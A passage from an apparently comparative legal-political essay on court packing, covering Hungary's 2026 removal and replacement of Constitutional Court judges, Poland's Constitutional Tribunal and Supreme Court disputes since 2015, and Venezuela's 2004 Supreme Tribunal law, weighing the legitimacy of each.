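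The age limit took effect on 1 September and removed four more judges: the Court's president, Péter Polt, who had been chief prosecutor for most of the Orbán years, and Mária Haszonicsné Ádám, Miklós Juhász and Zoltán Lomnici. In its official reasons, reproduced in ma.hu's *Lejárt az Alkotmánybíróság elnökének és három alkotmánybírónak a megbízatása* (2026), the government describes the limit as the original rule from Hungary's transition to democracy. The rule had applied from the Court's foundation until Fidesz abolished it in 2013, a change that also covered sitting judges.

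This is a fair account of 2013, but it only partly fits the four judges of 2026. There was no age limit when Juhász joined the Court in 2020, Haszonicsné Ádám and Lomnici in 2023, and Polt in 2025, and parliament had promised each of them twelve years. However, they were in their late sixties or about 70 when they joined, so under the old rule none of them could have served more than a few years.

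Parliament elected five more judges on 15 September. Four could take their seats at once, and the fifth had to wait until Ágnes Czine's twelve-year term ended on 15 November. She would have left even without the amendment. Sereg (2026), in *Pillanatokon belül teljesen átrendeződik az Alkotmánybíróság*, counted six changes among fifteen judges within four months.

| Date in 2026 | Judges elected under Fidesz | Judges elected under Tisza | Total |
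|---|---|---|---|
| Early July | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 1 September | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| 2 November | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| From 15 November | 9 | 6 | 15 |

The Court could go on working in September with four empty seats, because its quorum is two-thirds of the judges in office, not of all seats.

Judges elected under Fidesz still had a majority in November, though Népszava notes that four of them were not purely Fidesz choices, because a small opposition party, LMP, had supported them in 2016. These four judges' twelve-year terms end in 2028. If Tisza keeps its two-thirds majority and replaces them, it will have chosen at least ten of the fifteen judges before the next regular election, in 2030. *Nem csak négyen kényszerülnek távozni az Alkotmánybíróságból* (Domány, 2026) reports that the age limit will shorten other judges' terms too, so further vacancies may come sooner.

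It is too early to say how the remaining Fidesz appointees will vote. On 2 November the Court elected Sonnevend as its president by 11 votes to 1 with two abstentions, according to Infostart's *Patyi András is kapott voksot az Alkotmánybíróság elnökválasztásán* (2026). Only five of the judges then on the Court had been elected under Tisza, so at least six of his votes came from judges elected under Fidesz. Kosař and Šipulová mention that packed judges sometimes defect to new rulers for strategic reasons. These judges may have done that, or they may have thought him the better candidate.

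The judges also did not protect their own colleagues when Fidesz challenged the amendment before the Court. They rejected the petition without considering its merits, mainly because the Court lacked jurisdiction. In 2013, Fidesz had removed the Court's power to review the content of constitutional amendments.

### The dispute over legitimacy

The changes of 2026 were themselves court packing, because parliament weakened the existing majority by irregularly removing five judges. Scholars disagree about when packing can be justified.

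*"Good" Court-Packing?* (Daly 2022) proposes examining five factors: the country's democratic context, the reformers' stated purpose, the other options they had, the process they followed, and the risk that their opponents will later do the same. Daly derived these factors from Turkey and Argentina, where he thinks governments had defensible reasons to change a court and the results were still bad.

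Tisza does best on the democratic context. It won a free election against a party that had spent sixteen years removing checks on its own power, and it received more votes than any other party in Hungary's democratic history. Sadurski still warns that Tisza's parliamentary majority exaggerates its mandate, and that Magyar is using Fidesz's own methods against it. The same electoral system gave both parties their supermajorities, so a two-thirds vote in Hungary's parliament is weaker evidence of broad agreement than it sounds.

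The stated purpose of restoring an independent court is also a good one, and the amendment supports it by giving the judges back their jurisdiction and the right to choose their president. A government that only wanted an obedient court would have had little reason to return either. The government gave much less explanation for some of the other changes. In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* (2026), Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek, three lawyers at the Helsinki Committee, complain that it justified the immediate removal of President Sulyok by citing little more than an extraordinary authorisation by the voters. They think he deserved to go, but that such an important step needed detailed reasons. Amnesty International's Hungarian branch wanted parliament to impeach him under the existing constitution, according to Logos Press' *Hungary returns to EU rule of law controversy over constitutional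 reform*, which relays Reuters.

Tisza could also have waited for seats on the Court to become vacant. Kosař and Šipulová say that doing nothing can be the best choice when the packed judges' terms will end soon. Czine's term and those of the four judges elected in 2016 would have ended by the end of 2028, leaving Tisza five regular vacancies to fill. But five seats would not have been a majority, and the judges elected from 2020 onwards could have stayed into the 2030s. For most of the new government's four-year term, a court that Fidesz had chosen could have struck down its laws. Whether that was a serious danger depends on how those judges would have behaved, which nobody could know in July.

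Fazekas and two fellow lawyers would have gone further than Tisza did. They argue that parliament should have ended the terms of every judge whom one party had chosen without meaningful participation by the opposition. This would have removed more judges, but it would have removed them for the defect that made the Court illegitimate. An age limit removes a judge of 71 but not a judge of 55 whom Fidesz chose in the same way. Their argument is persuasive about fairness between the judges. But their proposal would have given Tisza a large majority of the seats at once, unless parliament had first changed how it chose replacements, which they also wanted.

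The process is much harder to defend. The government published the draft on 22 June and allowed comments until 27 June. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) points out that Hungarian law requires at least eight days even for ordinary bills. Tisza had a reason to hurry, since Hungary risked losing funds that the EU had frozen over rule-of-law concerns, but the changes to the Court's membership could have waited a few more weeks.

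Parliament also did not wait for advice from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. Sulyok had asked the Commission for an opinion on 29 May. The Commission's president discussed the timing of the amendment with ministers in Budapest on 2 July, and parliament passed it eleven days later. The Commission then switched from its urgent procedure to an ordinary one. Its experts returned in October, and on 27 November Sereg (2026), in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*, reported that the Commission would take up the Hungarian questions, including some from the government, on 11–12 December. The opinion will not be binding, and it will come after all six replacements have taken their seats.

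The Commission may follow its earlier reasoning, which Fazekas and colleagues endorse. It has accepted that a government can override judges' protection from removal to restore the rule of law if it justifies the step clearly, consults widely, acts proportionately and lets an independent procedure choose the successors. Tisza clearly failed on consultation and on the choice of successors.

#### Cause and means

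Kosař and Šipulová ask about aim and method separately, on the model of just war theory. A government needs a just cause, and it must then use acceptable means. Packing by a previous government can supply the cause, but the new rulers have to show that the earlier packing was illegitimate.

They suggest that European judgments against Hungary and Poland relieve the new rulers of much of this burden. The judgments are of limited help here, because C-286/12 concerned ordinary judges and *Baka* concerned the president of the Supreme Court. Neither covered how Fidesz filled the Constitutional Court. Its appointments there followed the rules in force, as Fazekas and colleagues concede, but Fidesz had written those rules alone and for its own benefit. Still, the abolition of all-party nomination, the extra seats and the research on the Court's rulings make a strong case for a just cause.

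The means are more doubtful, and some of Fidesz's better arguments are about them. Balázs Hidvéghi, a Fidesz member of parliament, says in Infostart's *Hidvéghi Balázs* (2026) that Tisza wrote retroactive rules to fit particular people, and he calls the result political revenge. The complaint is strongest in Hende's case, because a cap on politicians' careers has no obvious connection with judicial independence, and it removed him for something he had done lawfully before joining the Court.

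The charge is weaker for the age limit, because 70 was the rule for more than twenty years and it also binds the judges Tisza has chosen. One of them, Árpád Gábor Orosz, is 67, so he cannot finish his nine-year term. *A tiszás cinizmus az egyik friss alkotmánybírójuk karrierjét is derékba törheti* (2026), an article in the pro-Fidesz newspaper Magyar Nemzet, treats this as evidence of cynicism and suggests that Tisza may later change the limit. The charge will be hard to answer if Tisza does, but if Orosz leaves at 70, that will be evidence that the rule applied to everyone.

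The judges Tisza removed can now use arguments from the two European judgments that Fidesz lost. In 2012 the EU Court objected that judges had suddenly lost years they expected to serve, and in 2026 the four older judges had seven weeks' notice. Baka won because parliament had ended his term in the constitution, where no Hungarian court could review it. Parliament ended the terms of all five judges the same way in 2026. Their cases differ from his because nobody has shown that Tisza was punishing them for public criticism, but the complaint about access to a court does not depend on that. Fidesz's own conduct in 2012 does not make the removals lawful, though it may make the party's indignation hard to take seriously.

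Some objections go beyond procedure. The American conservative Heritage Foundation (2026) argues that the amendment rearranges power in Hungary to make future resistance to Brussels harder. This is partly a policy argument that would apply to many changes of government. By contrast, Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, asks whether Magyar can repair the rule of law without breaking it. The article's summary calls the dismissals of Sulyok and Polt perilous but necessary.

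#### Who chooses the replacements

The most serious objection is to how Tisza chose the new judges. The amendment kept the 2010 nomination system, and Tisza nominated and elected all six replacements alone. According to ČT24, Amnesty International complained that parliament filled Hende's seat within days of learning the candidate's name, although it had 60 days to do so. Amnesty also said that one party had made the choice without professional or political consultation, just as under Orbán.

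Amnesty and the Helsinki Committee both considered Sonnevend a suitable judge, and even Tibor Navracsics, a former minister under Orbán, called him an excellent candidate. Most commentators outside Fidesz thought equally well of the other five. The procedure is still a problem, because the next party with two-thirds of parliament can use it to appoint bad judges. Magyar Nemzet's *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság új elnökét* (2026) points out that Sonnevend published an essay in May arguing that a country may in some circumstances end the terms of sitting constitutional judges early. Two months later he took a seat left vacant by such a removal, which puts him in an awkward position.

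Fidesz has already begun to treat the new judges as illegitimate. Infostart's *Máris politikai vita robbant ki az Alkotmánybíróság új elnöke körül* (2026) quotes an opposition statement that accuses Sonnevend of usurping Hende's seat and promises that, once the rule of law returns, those who helped Tisza will soon end up where they belong. Daly describes this risk of repetition. He argues that a government in Argentina packed the Supreme Court in good faith in the 1980s and that later presidents exploited the precedent. Kosař and Šipulová reserve the word cyclical for courts that governments have packed at least three times, after successive changes of power, and Hungary has now had two rounds.

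Tisza could reduce the risk by giving up its power to choose judges alone. Fazekas and colleagues propose giving the opposition a real role in elections to the Court, with a safeguard to stop it from blocking every candidate, because a minority that can refuse all nominees could slowly empty the Court. Tisza has the votes to make this change now, and could also make it in the new constitution. Magyar opened public discussion of the drafting procedure on 4 December 2026, and TASS's *Magyar announces start of drafting new Hungarian constitution* reports that he plans a referendum on the text in 2027.

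## Poland after 2015

Law and Justice (PiS), a national-conservative party, won Poland's parliamentary election of October 2015 with about 37% of the vote. It took 235 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house, enough to pass ordinary laws. Amending the constitution takes two-thirds of the Sejm, or 307 votes if everyone attends. PiS therefore couldn't rewrite constitutional rules that got in its way, as Orbán's party could in Hungary. It had to find ways around them, and in several places it broke them, so European courts could later point to specific illegal acts. The coalition that defeated PiS in 2023 also lacks the votes to amend the constitution, and it has found the damage very hard to repair.

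### Two elections for the same seats

The Constitutional Tribunal decides whether Polish laws comply with the constitution. The Sejm elects the Tribunal's fifteen judges by an ordinary majority for nine-year terms. A governing party can therefore fill any vacant seat, but it has no lawful way to create a vacancy. Rishan (2024), in *Constitutional Court Regression in Post-Democratic Transition*, credits the Tribunal with protecting rights and enforcing the limits of each institution's powers between 1997, when Poland adopted its present constitution, and 2015.

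PiS's opponents made the first irregular move. Civic Platform, the centrist party that had governed since 2007, expected to lose the election. In June 2015 its coalition passed a law that let the outgoing Sejm elect successors to every judge whose term ended that year. Three of those terms ended in early November, before the new Sejm first met, and two in December, after it had. On 8 October the outgoing Sejm filled all five seats.

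President Andrzej Duda, who came from PiS, refused to swear in any of the five judges the old Sejm had elected. In late November the new Sejm declared their elections void, and on 2 December it elected five judges of its own. Duda swore in four of them that night, hours before the Tribunal was due to rule on the dispute. The Tribunal then held that the old Sejm had properly filled the three seats that fell vacant in November but had no right to fill the two that fell vacant in December. It also said the president had to swear in the three November judges without delay.

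President Andrzej Duda never swore in the three judges lawfully elected in October 2015. Two of the judges PiS had elected were lawful, but the other three had taken the October judges' seats. *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, records that the three judges elected in October could not take up their duties and that the PiS judges sat in their place.

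Duda could do this because an ordinary statute requires the judges to take an oath before the president. The constitution says that the Sejm elects the judges and does not mention an oath. Few people had thought this gave the president a power to refuse, but the statute named nobody else who could hear the oath, and the Tribunal had no way to make Duda hear it.

Civic Platform's conduct also weakened the opposition's case. It had tried to fill two seats that belonged to the next Sejm, so PiS could say that both sides were packing the Tribunal. The charge was accurate for only those two of the five seats, and the Tribunal had already corrected the overreach. But which seats Civic Platform could fill depended on when five judges' terms expired, which was hard to explain to voters. Versteeg notes that support for PiS rose after it began attacking the courts and other institutions, to as much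 as 47% in some polls. She attributes this mainly to a booming economy and generous social programmes.

### A quorum the Tribunal could not meet

The Tribunal's president, Andrzej Rzepliński, let the two lawful newcomers hear cases but not the three rivals, which gave him twelve working judges. On 22 December 2015 PiS passed an amendment that required at least thirteen judges to sit in the most important cases, up from nine. Rzepliński could reach thirteen only by seating at least one of the rivals.

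The amendment also required a two-thirds majority for rulings by the full bench. Under the old rules, five votes out of nine could strike down a law, but now it would take at least nine out of thirteen. The Tribunal had to wait months before hearing a case and take cases in the order they arrived, so challenges to PiS's new laws would have to wait behind older cases. Delay alone helped PiS, because a Polish statute, like a Hungarian one, stays in force until the court strikes it down.

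PiS brought the amendment into force immediately, so that it would govern the Tribunal's review of the amendment. The twelve judges refused to apply it in that review, saying that the constitution made them subject only to the constitution itself. On 9 March 2016 they struck it down, with the two PiS appointees dissenting.

Prime Minister Beata Szydło's government then declined to publish the judgment. The constitution requires immediate publication, and a ruling takes effect when it appears in the official journal, which the prime minister's office controls. The government argued that twelve judges could not issue a valid ruling when the law required thirteen. This argument was circular, because the judges had been deciding whether that requirement was valid.

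Many lower courts and local authorities said they would follow the unpublished rulings anyway. In June 2018 the government published three important rulings from 2016, but stated in a note that the Tribunal had issued them unlawfully. By then parliament had replaced the laws they concerned. A later law lowered the number of judges needed for a full bench to eleven, which is still the rule.

### A new president and a vice-president on leave

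Rzepliński's term ended on 19 December 2016. The vice-president, Stanisław Biernat, would normally have taken charge until the judges proposed a successor, but days earlier PiS had passed a law that let Duda name an acting president instead. He chose Julia Przyłębska, one of the two lawful PiS appointees. She admitted the three rivals to the bench and, the same day, called the judges' assembly that proposes candidates for the permanent post.

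One of the fifteen judges could not reach the assembly in time. Eight of the fourteen present refused to vote and asked for a postponement so that the fifteenth could attend. The other six, including the three rivals, voted without them and put forward Przyłębska. Duda appointed her the next day. Nine years later, the EU Court of Justice found the appointment seriously irregular because the Polish constitution allowed the assembly to present only candidates supported by a majority of the judges.

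The Tribunal's presidency mattered because the president assigns judges to cases. In the spring of 2017, Przyłębska put Biernat on leave until his term ended in June, telling him to use up his accumulated holiday. He kept his title and salary but heard no cases. Meanwhile, PiS's justice minister and prosecutor general, Zbigniew Ziobro, challenged the Sejm's 2010 election of three other judges and used the challenge to have them excluded from cases.

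By that spring PiS had elected eight of the fifteen judges, a majority that depended on counting the three rivals. Of the seven older judges, one was on leave and three faced exclusion, so only three could work normally. PiS had gained control within about eighteen months, half the time Fidesz had needed in Hungary, without dismissing any judges.

### The Supreme Court

The Supreme Court hears final appeals in civil and criminal cases and rules on the validity of elections. In July 2017, after large street protests, Duda vetoed PiS's first bill to remake the court, but he signed a revised version in December. PiS added seats and at the same time removed judges through a seemingly neutral retirement age, so Kosař and Šipulová cite Poland as an example of both methods.

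The new law cut the retirement age from 70 to 65, which affected 27 of the court's 72 judges. One of them was its head, Małgorzata Gersdorf, although the constitution gave her a six-year term that ran until 2020. A judge who wanted to stay had to ask Duda, who could refuse without giving reasons, and the judge could not appeal. The number of seats rose to 120. Accounts give the earlier figure as 81 or 93, probably because some count sitting judges and others count posts.

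PiS also took control of who could fill the seats. The National Council of the Judiciary nominates judges at every level, and the president appoints them. Fifteen of the council's 25 members are judges, who used to be chosen by other judges. A second law in December 2017 gave that choice to the Sejm and ended the sitting members' terms early. PiS pointed out that the constitution does not say who elects the fifteen. After the change, 23 of the 25 members were either politicians or chosen by politicians.

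The Supreme Court also gained a Disciplinary Chamber, which could punish judges throughout the country, suspend them and lift their immunity from prosecution. Duda filled it entirely with the new council's nominees. PiS could now pressure judges it had not replaced, including lower-court judges it would have needed decades to replace.

### Orders that brought judges back and orders that did not

The judges over 65 lost their posts on 4 July 2018. Gersdorf refused to accept this and kept coming to work. The European Commission sued Poland in October in case C-619/18, and on 19 October the vice-president of the EU Court of Justice issued an interim order requiring Poland, while the case was pending, to let the judges return to the same posts and not to appoint anyone in their place. The judges went back to work, and in November parliament passed a law restoring them as if they had never left.

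The final judgment, on 24 June 2019, found that Poland had violated the principle that governments may not remove judges at will. Poland said it was only bringing judges' retirement age into line with the general one. The court doubted this, because the law let the president decide which judges could stay. Unlike the 2012 ruling on Hungary's retirement age, the judgment was based on judicial independence. Gersdorf completed her term in 2020.

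The Disciplinary Chamber was much harder to stop. In April 2020 the EU court ordered Poland to suspend the chamber's power to hear disciplinary cases against judges. The chamber kept lifting judges' immunity and suspending them from work, and the government said the order did not cover these actions. On 14 July 2021 the Constitutional Tribunal held that such interim orders about Polish courts did not bind Poland. The next day the EU court ruled that the chamber was not independent.

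The EU court fined Poland €1 million a day from autumn 2021 for disobeying a further interim order. Parliament abolished the chamber in July 2022 but let its members move to other parts of the Supreme Court. The judges it had suspended returned one by one. Igor Tuleya, a Warsaw judge and prominent critic of PiS, waited two years to return. The fines continued until June 2023 because the government had not changed other rules the order covered. The daily rate was halved in April 2023, and the fines came to more than €500 million in total. The Independent reports that the Commission had also suspended payments of EU funds.

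The dispute over the three rival judges reached the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg through a case brought by Xero Flor, a company that grew lawn turf. The company wanted more compensation for damage by wild animals and had asked the Constitutional Tribunal to review the rules that limited its claim. A panel of five that included Mariusz Muszyński, one of the rival judges, dismissed the complaint in 2017. In May 2021 the Strasbourg court held in *Xero Flor v. Poland* that his presence had denied the company a hearing by a "tribunal established by law".

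Muszyński stayed on the Tribunal, which ruled in November 2021 that the right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights did not apply to its own proceedings. He left when his nine-year term ended in December 2024. The three judges elected in October 2015 never heard a case, and their terms would have ended in November 2024.

| Ruling | Whom it concerned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
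| Constitutional Tribunal, December 2015 | Three judges waiting to take the oath | They never took their seats |
| EU Court of Justice, C-619/18, October 2018 and June 2019 | Supreme Court judges over 65 | They returned to the same posts |
| EU Court of Justice, C-791/19, April 2020 and July 2021 | Judges facing the Disciplinary Chamber | The chamber worked until 2022, and some suspended judges waited two years |
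| European Court of Human Rights, *Xero Flor*, May 2021 | A company whose case a rival judge had heard | The rival judge served out his term |

The EU court's order in C-619/18 worked partly because it was fast. It came fifteen weeks after the judges lost their posts, and it barred Poland from filling them, so Gersdorf's colleagues could return without anyone else having to leave. In Hungary, the court ruled after successors had already taken over. The three judges elected to Poland's Constitutional Tribunal could take their seats only if the three judges already in them left, and the government relied on the judges in those seats.

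PiS also gave up less by obeying the ruling in C-619/18 than it would have by obeying fully over the Disciplinary Chamber. It controlled nominations to the Supreme Court and had many new seats to fill, so it could let the older judges return and wait for them to leave. When Gersdorf's term ended, Duda replaced her with Małgorzata Manowska, whom the new council had nominated to the court. The Disciplinary Chamber was PiS's main means of punishing judges who defied it, and PiS chose to pay the fines for months rather than give it up.

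The threat of fines helps explain why Poland complied more with the EU court than with the Strasbourg court, which can award compensation but cannot impose daily penalties. But fines alone did not make Poland comply quickly. With so few rulings to compare, it is hard to separate the effect of the fines from that of timing.

### A government that could not repeal the changes

A coalition led by Donald Tusk took office in December 2023. It had enough votes to pass laws, but not the three-fifths of the Sejm needed to override a presidential veto. President Duda stayed in office until August 2025, and his successor, Karol Nawrocki, also had PiS's support.

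President Duda could hold up bills without vetoing them, because a Polish president can send a bill to the Constitutional Tribunal before signing it. He did this with bills to reform the Tribunal and the nomination council, and they could not take effect without his signature. In 2016 PiS had needed a Tribunal that could not stop its new laws. Once the party was in opposition, it could use the captured Tribunal to stop the new government's laws.

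The government responded by treating the Tribunal as illegitimate. In March 2024 the Sejm resolved that Muszyński and the successors of the other two rivals, who had died in 2017, were not judges. The government then stopped publishing the Tribunal's judgments. According to Notes from Poland's *Chaos at Poland's constitutional court* (2026), it ignored the Tribunal's rulings and refused until 2026 to nominate judges for vacant seats.

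PiS had also refused to publish judgments, citing a quorum rule it had just invented. Tusk's government could cite *Xero Flor*, but that judgment covered a panel that included a rival judge, and many panels had none. By ignoring all the Tribunal's rulings, the government was deciding for itself which limits on its power were valid, and a less scrupulous government could do the same.

In December 2025 the EU Court of Justice gave Tusk's government much broader support. It held in Case C-448/23 that two Tribunal judgments of 2021, which had rejected the authority of EU law and of the EU court's own rulings, violated EU law. It also found that the Tribunal as a whole was not an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, because the three rivals in 2015 and Przyłębska in 2016 had been appointed irregularly. Diritti Comparati's *What goes around comes around* counts the ruling as the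 court's fifth against Poland over judicial independence.

Notes from Poland (2025) reported that a former PiS prime minister called the EU court's ruling a "usurpation" of power. Przemysław Rosati, the head of Poland's bar council, said in XYZ's *Poland's Constitutional Tribunal fails to meet the standards of an impartial court* that Poland had to comply or risk further fines. But the EU court could not appoint Polish judges. By the time of the ruling, Przyłębska and Muszyński had left the Tribunal, and any new judges would have to take an oath before Nawrocki.

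### The same dispute over oaths in 2026

By early 2026, vacancies had left the Tribunal with only nine judges, all elected under PiS. Infostart's *Alkotmányos káosz fenyeget Lengyelországban* (2026) notes that this was two fewer than a full bench requires. The coalition then changed course, and on 13 March the Sejm elected six judges.

On 1 April Nawrocki swore in two of the six new judges, Magdalena Bentkowska and Dariusz Szostek. That brought the Tribunal to eleven judges, which his office said was enough for it to function. The office said it was still examining whether the Sejm had elected the other four properly. Admitting only two also left the judges from the PiS years with a majority of nine to two. Admitting all six would have made it nine to six.

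The government argued that the president's role was ceremonial and that he could not pick among judges the Sejm had elected. On 9 April all six took an oath in the Sejm, addressed to the absent president. Zbigniew Bogucki, the head of President Nawrocki's office, said that by taking the oath there they had given up their posts, according to Anews' *Poland heads for constitutional crisis as gov't bypasses president on judge swearing-in* (2026). Gregorík's *V Poľsku zložili sľuby sudcovia Ústavného súdu bez účasti prezidenta* reports that Bogucki also accused the coalition of acting only once it had the prospect of a majority. He had a point about the timing, since the coalition had left seats empty for more than a year, but its motive does not affect whether the Sejm had the right to fill them.

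The Tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, had been a senior prosecutor under PiS. He let Bentkowska and Szostek start work and turned the other four away. In September the Sejm elected Maciej Berek, who had been a minister under Tusk until mid-year. Nawrocki refused to swear him in, saying Berek did not meet the formal requirements, and Berek also took his oath in the Sejm. Fakti.bg's *Head of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal* reports that Tusk had described Berek as a close political associate. PiS had similarly put its own members of parliament on the Tribunal, but a government trying to restore an independent court would have done better to choose someone else.

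The Venice Commission largely supported the government on the oath. According to UA.News' *Maciej Berek takes oath in Sejm without Karol Nawrocki*, the Commission said the president had to accept the judges' oaths urgently. If he refused, they could take the oath in his absence, provided they addressed it to him and delivered it to him in the form the law required. Nawrocki replied that the constitution does not mention the decisions of international courts or the advice of foreign commissions, as UA.News' *Nawrocki says judges take office after oath before president* reports.

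The Sejm elected judges to eight of the Tribunal's fifteen seats in 2026, but five of them (Berek, Marcin Dziurda, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, Krystian Markiewicz and Maciej Taborowski) had taken their oaths only in the Sejm. Nawrocki maintains that those five do not count, which would leave the Tribunal with at most ten judges, too few for a full bench. If they do count, judges elected under PiS have lost their majority.

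### Who could suspend the Tribunal's president

On 30 October Korwin-Piotrowska announced that, as the longest-serving judge, she was suspending Święczkowski and his deputy, Bartłomiej Sochański, for a month and taking charge of the Tribunal. She had been elected to it only in March, so she was presumably counting her earlier years as a judge. After Święczkowski's supporters cut through the fence with a power tool, police surrounded the building and kept him out. Nawrocki, who was flying to Senegal, turned back.

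Korwin-Piotrowska accused Święczkowski of neglecting ordinary citizens. She said that he had not decided a single constitutional complaint from a citizen in 2026, and that the four judgments he had prepared all answered requests from the president or the nomination council in its earlier form. She said one complaint had waited since January 2017. RMF24's *Sędzia Anna Korwin-Piotrowska wydała nowy komunikat* reports these figures, which come from one side of the dispute but should be easy to check against the Tribunal's records.

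In *Whose Coup?* (2026), Scheppele, Pech and Kisilowski call the suspension an important and necessary step towards restoring the rule of law. The constitutional lawyer Mateusz Radajewski replies that the law provides no way to suspend the Tribunal's president, and that Święczkowski therefore remains in office. In the title of his Rzeczpospolita article, *Co jeśli inny sędzia zarządzi przerwę w czynnościach Anny Korwin-Piotrowskiej?* (2026), he asks what would happen if another judge suspended Korwin-Piotrowska in turn.

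The Venice Commission's opinion suggests that the five are lawful judges, but it does not settle whether any one of them had the power to remove the Tribunal's president. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights in Warsaw called the legal basis for the removals doubtful and urged the parties to reach agreement, according to iDNES.cz's *Bývalí předsedové polského ústavního soudu podpořili změny ve vedení. Naopak kritizovali Nawrockého* (2026). Former presidents of the Tribunal supported the change in leadership because they thought the Tribunal could not otherwise return to protecting citizens' rights.

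Święczkowski and Sochański appealed to the Supreme Court, which decided on 6 November that it had no jurisdiction and sent the matter back to the Tribunal. In mid-November an assembly of judges called by Korwin-Piotrowska lifted both men's immunity so that prosecutors could bring charges. Święczkowski said that no valid assembly had taken place. Nawrocki's office had said of an earlier meeting that only the Tribunal's president could call one and that too few judges had attended.

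On 26 November a disciplinary court of three Tribunal judges suspended Święczkowski for twelve months, mainly because he had kept the five judges from working. The presiding judge, Bentkowska, also said that he had ignored an interim measure in which Strasbourg told the Polish authorities not to obstruct them, according to Federalna's *Predsjednik Ustavnog suda Poljske suspendovan na 12 mjeseci zbog spora u pravosuđu* (2026). OKO.press' *TK zawiesił prezesa Święczkowskiego na 12 miesięcy* (2026) describes the decision as the first ruling on whether the October suspension was lawful.

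The panel's decision is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubted the suspension. Panel members Markiewicz and Taborowski were among the five judges Święczkowski had kept out. RMF24's *Jest decyzja ws. Święczkowskiego. Sąd dyscyplinarny TK poinformował* reports that his lawyers asked all three panel members to withdraw, and that Berek, another of the five, rejected the request. The new judges had ruled on a dispute in which their own posts were at stake, though they could say that no other court had been willing to decide it. Święczkowski declared the decision void.

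The night before, the European Court of Human Rights had resumed work on more than 1,600 cases about irregularities in the Polish courts during the PiS years, according to Europa Press' *El Tribunal Constitucional de Polonia suspende a su expresidente*. Justice Minister Waldemar Żurek said the government already had a solution, a rule-of-law bill awaiting Nawrocki's signature.

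## Venezuela's court law of 2004

In May 2004, President Hugo Chávez's supporters in Venezuela's parliament passed a single law that added seats to the country's highest court, the Supreme Tribunal of Justice, and made its sitting members easier to remove. Chávez's coalition had only a slim majority in parliament, but it took control of the tribunal within seven months, faster than the governing parties in Hungary or Poland managed. The tribunal later dismissed hundreds of lower-court judges.

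### A tribunal split ten to ten

Hardly anyone defended the old courts when Chávez took office in 1999. In a 1998 survey, only 0.8% of Venezuelans expressed confidence in the judiciary, according to Human Rights Watch's 2008 chapter *The Courts*. A constituent assembly declared a judicial emergency, and its emergency commission removed hundreds of judges. The new constitution created the Supreme Tribunal, with twenty justices serving single twelve-year terms. The National Assembly, Venezuela's parliament, could dismiss a justice only by a two-thirds vote, and only after the citizen branch (the attorney general, the ombudsman and the comptroller) had found that the justice had committed a serious offence.

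The constituent assembly chose the first twenty justices in March 2000, almost unanimously. Chávez's coalition had won 121 of the assembly's 128 ordinary seats with about 60% of the vote, according to *The Death of the Autonomous Venezuelan Judiciary* (Bennaim, 2020). His own side had therefore largely chosen the tribunal, yet by early 2004 Venezuelan lawyers generally believed that ten of the twenty justices opposed him.

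Two disputes had exposed the split. The first followed a coup in April 2002, in which opponents of Chávez briefly overthrew him. That August a narrow majority of the tribunal held that there was too little evidence to open a criminal investigation of four generals accused of taking part. The second was about a petition for a referendum to recall Chávez. In March 2004 the National Electoral Council threw out 876,017 of the petition's 2,708,510 signatures, leaving too few to force a vote.

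The tribunal decides many cases in six specialised chambers. Two of the three justices in the electoral chamber sided with the opposition, and the chamber ruled that the signatures were valid. A week later the constitutional chamber, where Chávez's allies had a majority, claimed jurisdiction and overruled the electoral chamber. The opposition had to start collecting signatures again.

Chávez's allies therefore already controlled the chamber that had the last word. They could not rely on the full tribunal, which had ruled for the generals, or on the electoral chamber, which would normally hear further disputes about the recall.

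### What the law changed

Chávez signed the law a day after the National Assembly passed it. The law raised the number of justices from 20 to 32 and made them easier to appoint. A nominee who failed to win two-thirds of the Assembly in three rounds of voting could win by a simple majority in the fourth. Venezuelan lawyers disagreed about whether the constitution required two-thirds, but all 20 sitting justices had won that margin. Under the new rule, Chávez's coalition had no reason to compromise in the first three rounds, because it could wait for the fourth.

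The law also created two ways to remove justices without the two-thirds vote. The first was suspension. If the citizen branch unanimously found that a justice had committed a serious offence and asked for their dismissal, the justice was suspended at once until the Assembly voted. The Assembly's president was supposed to call that vote within ten days, but the Assembly habitually missed such deadlines and nobody could enforce them. The coalition lacked the votes to dismiss a justice but could keep one suspended indefinitely by never holding the vote. The definition of a serious offence was also very broad and included decisions that harmed "the interests of the Nation".

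The second way was to annul a justice's appointment, which took only a simple majority. The Assembly could do this if the justice had given false information when selected, shown a public attitude that undermined the tribunal's prestige, or undermined the functioning of the judiciary. Human Rights Watch called this a ploy to get around the constitution, since annulling an appointment has the same effect as firing the justice.

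The law was probably unconstitutional. Human Rights Watch's *Rigging the Rule of Law* (2004), published a month after the law passed, points out that changing a law of this kind required a two-thirds vote, but the coalition had used a simple majority. The coalition had also altered the text after voting on it and merged articles to avoid debating each one. An independent court would have had good grounds to strike the law down, but that power belonged to the constitutional chamber, which Chávez's allies already controlled. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, by contrast, was still independent enough to strike down PiS's law on the tribunal's procedures.

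### The government's justification

Supporters of the law said that the justices had too much work. Human Rights Watch asked four sitting justices and a former one about this, and they said that only two or three of the six chambers had trouble keeping up. Even the tribunal's president, Iván Rincón Urdaneta, whom lawyers considered an ally of Chávez, said that the other chambers needed more justices only for administrative tasks, but staff could have done that work.

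Chávez's supporters also argued that opposition justices were deciding cases for political reasons. This complaint was more serious, and Roosevelt had no comparable one in 1937. After a coup removed an elected president, the tribunal refused to let prosecutors investigate four of the generals accused of joining it. It did so after recusing two pro-Chávez justices and bringing in substitutes. Human Rights Watch itself called the ruling highly questionable.

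The complaint could have justified clearer rules on recusal or an impartial inquiry into particular justices, but not letting one party choose twelve new justices and suspend old ones without a time limit. Rincón and the attorney general, along with a pro-Chávez legislator, assured Human Rights Watch that those with these powers would use them with restraint. But Iris Varela, a leading member of the coalition, said publicly that ten "coup-backing justices" should be off the tribunal and that the law would achieve this. Lawyers also counted ten justices as opponents of Chávez.

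### Two new seats in every chamber

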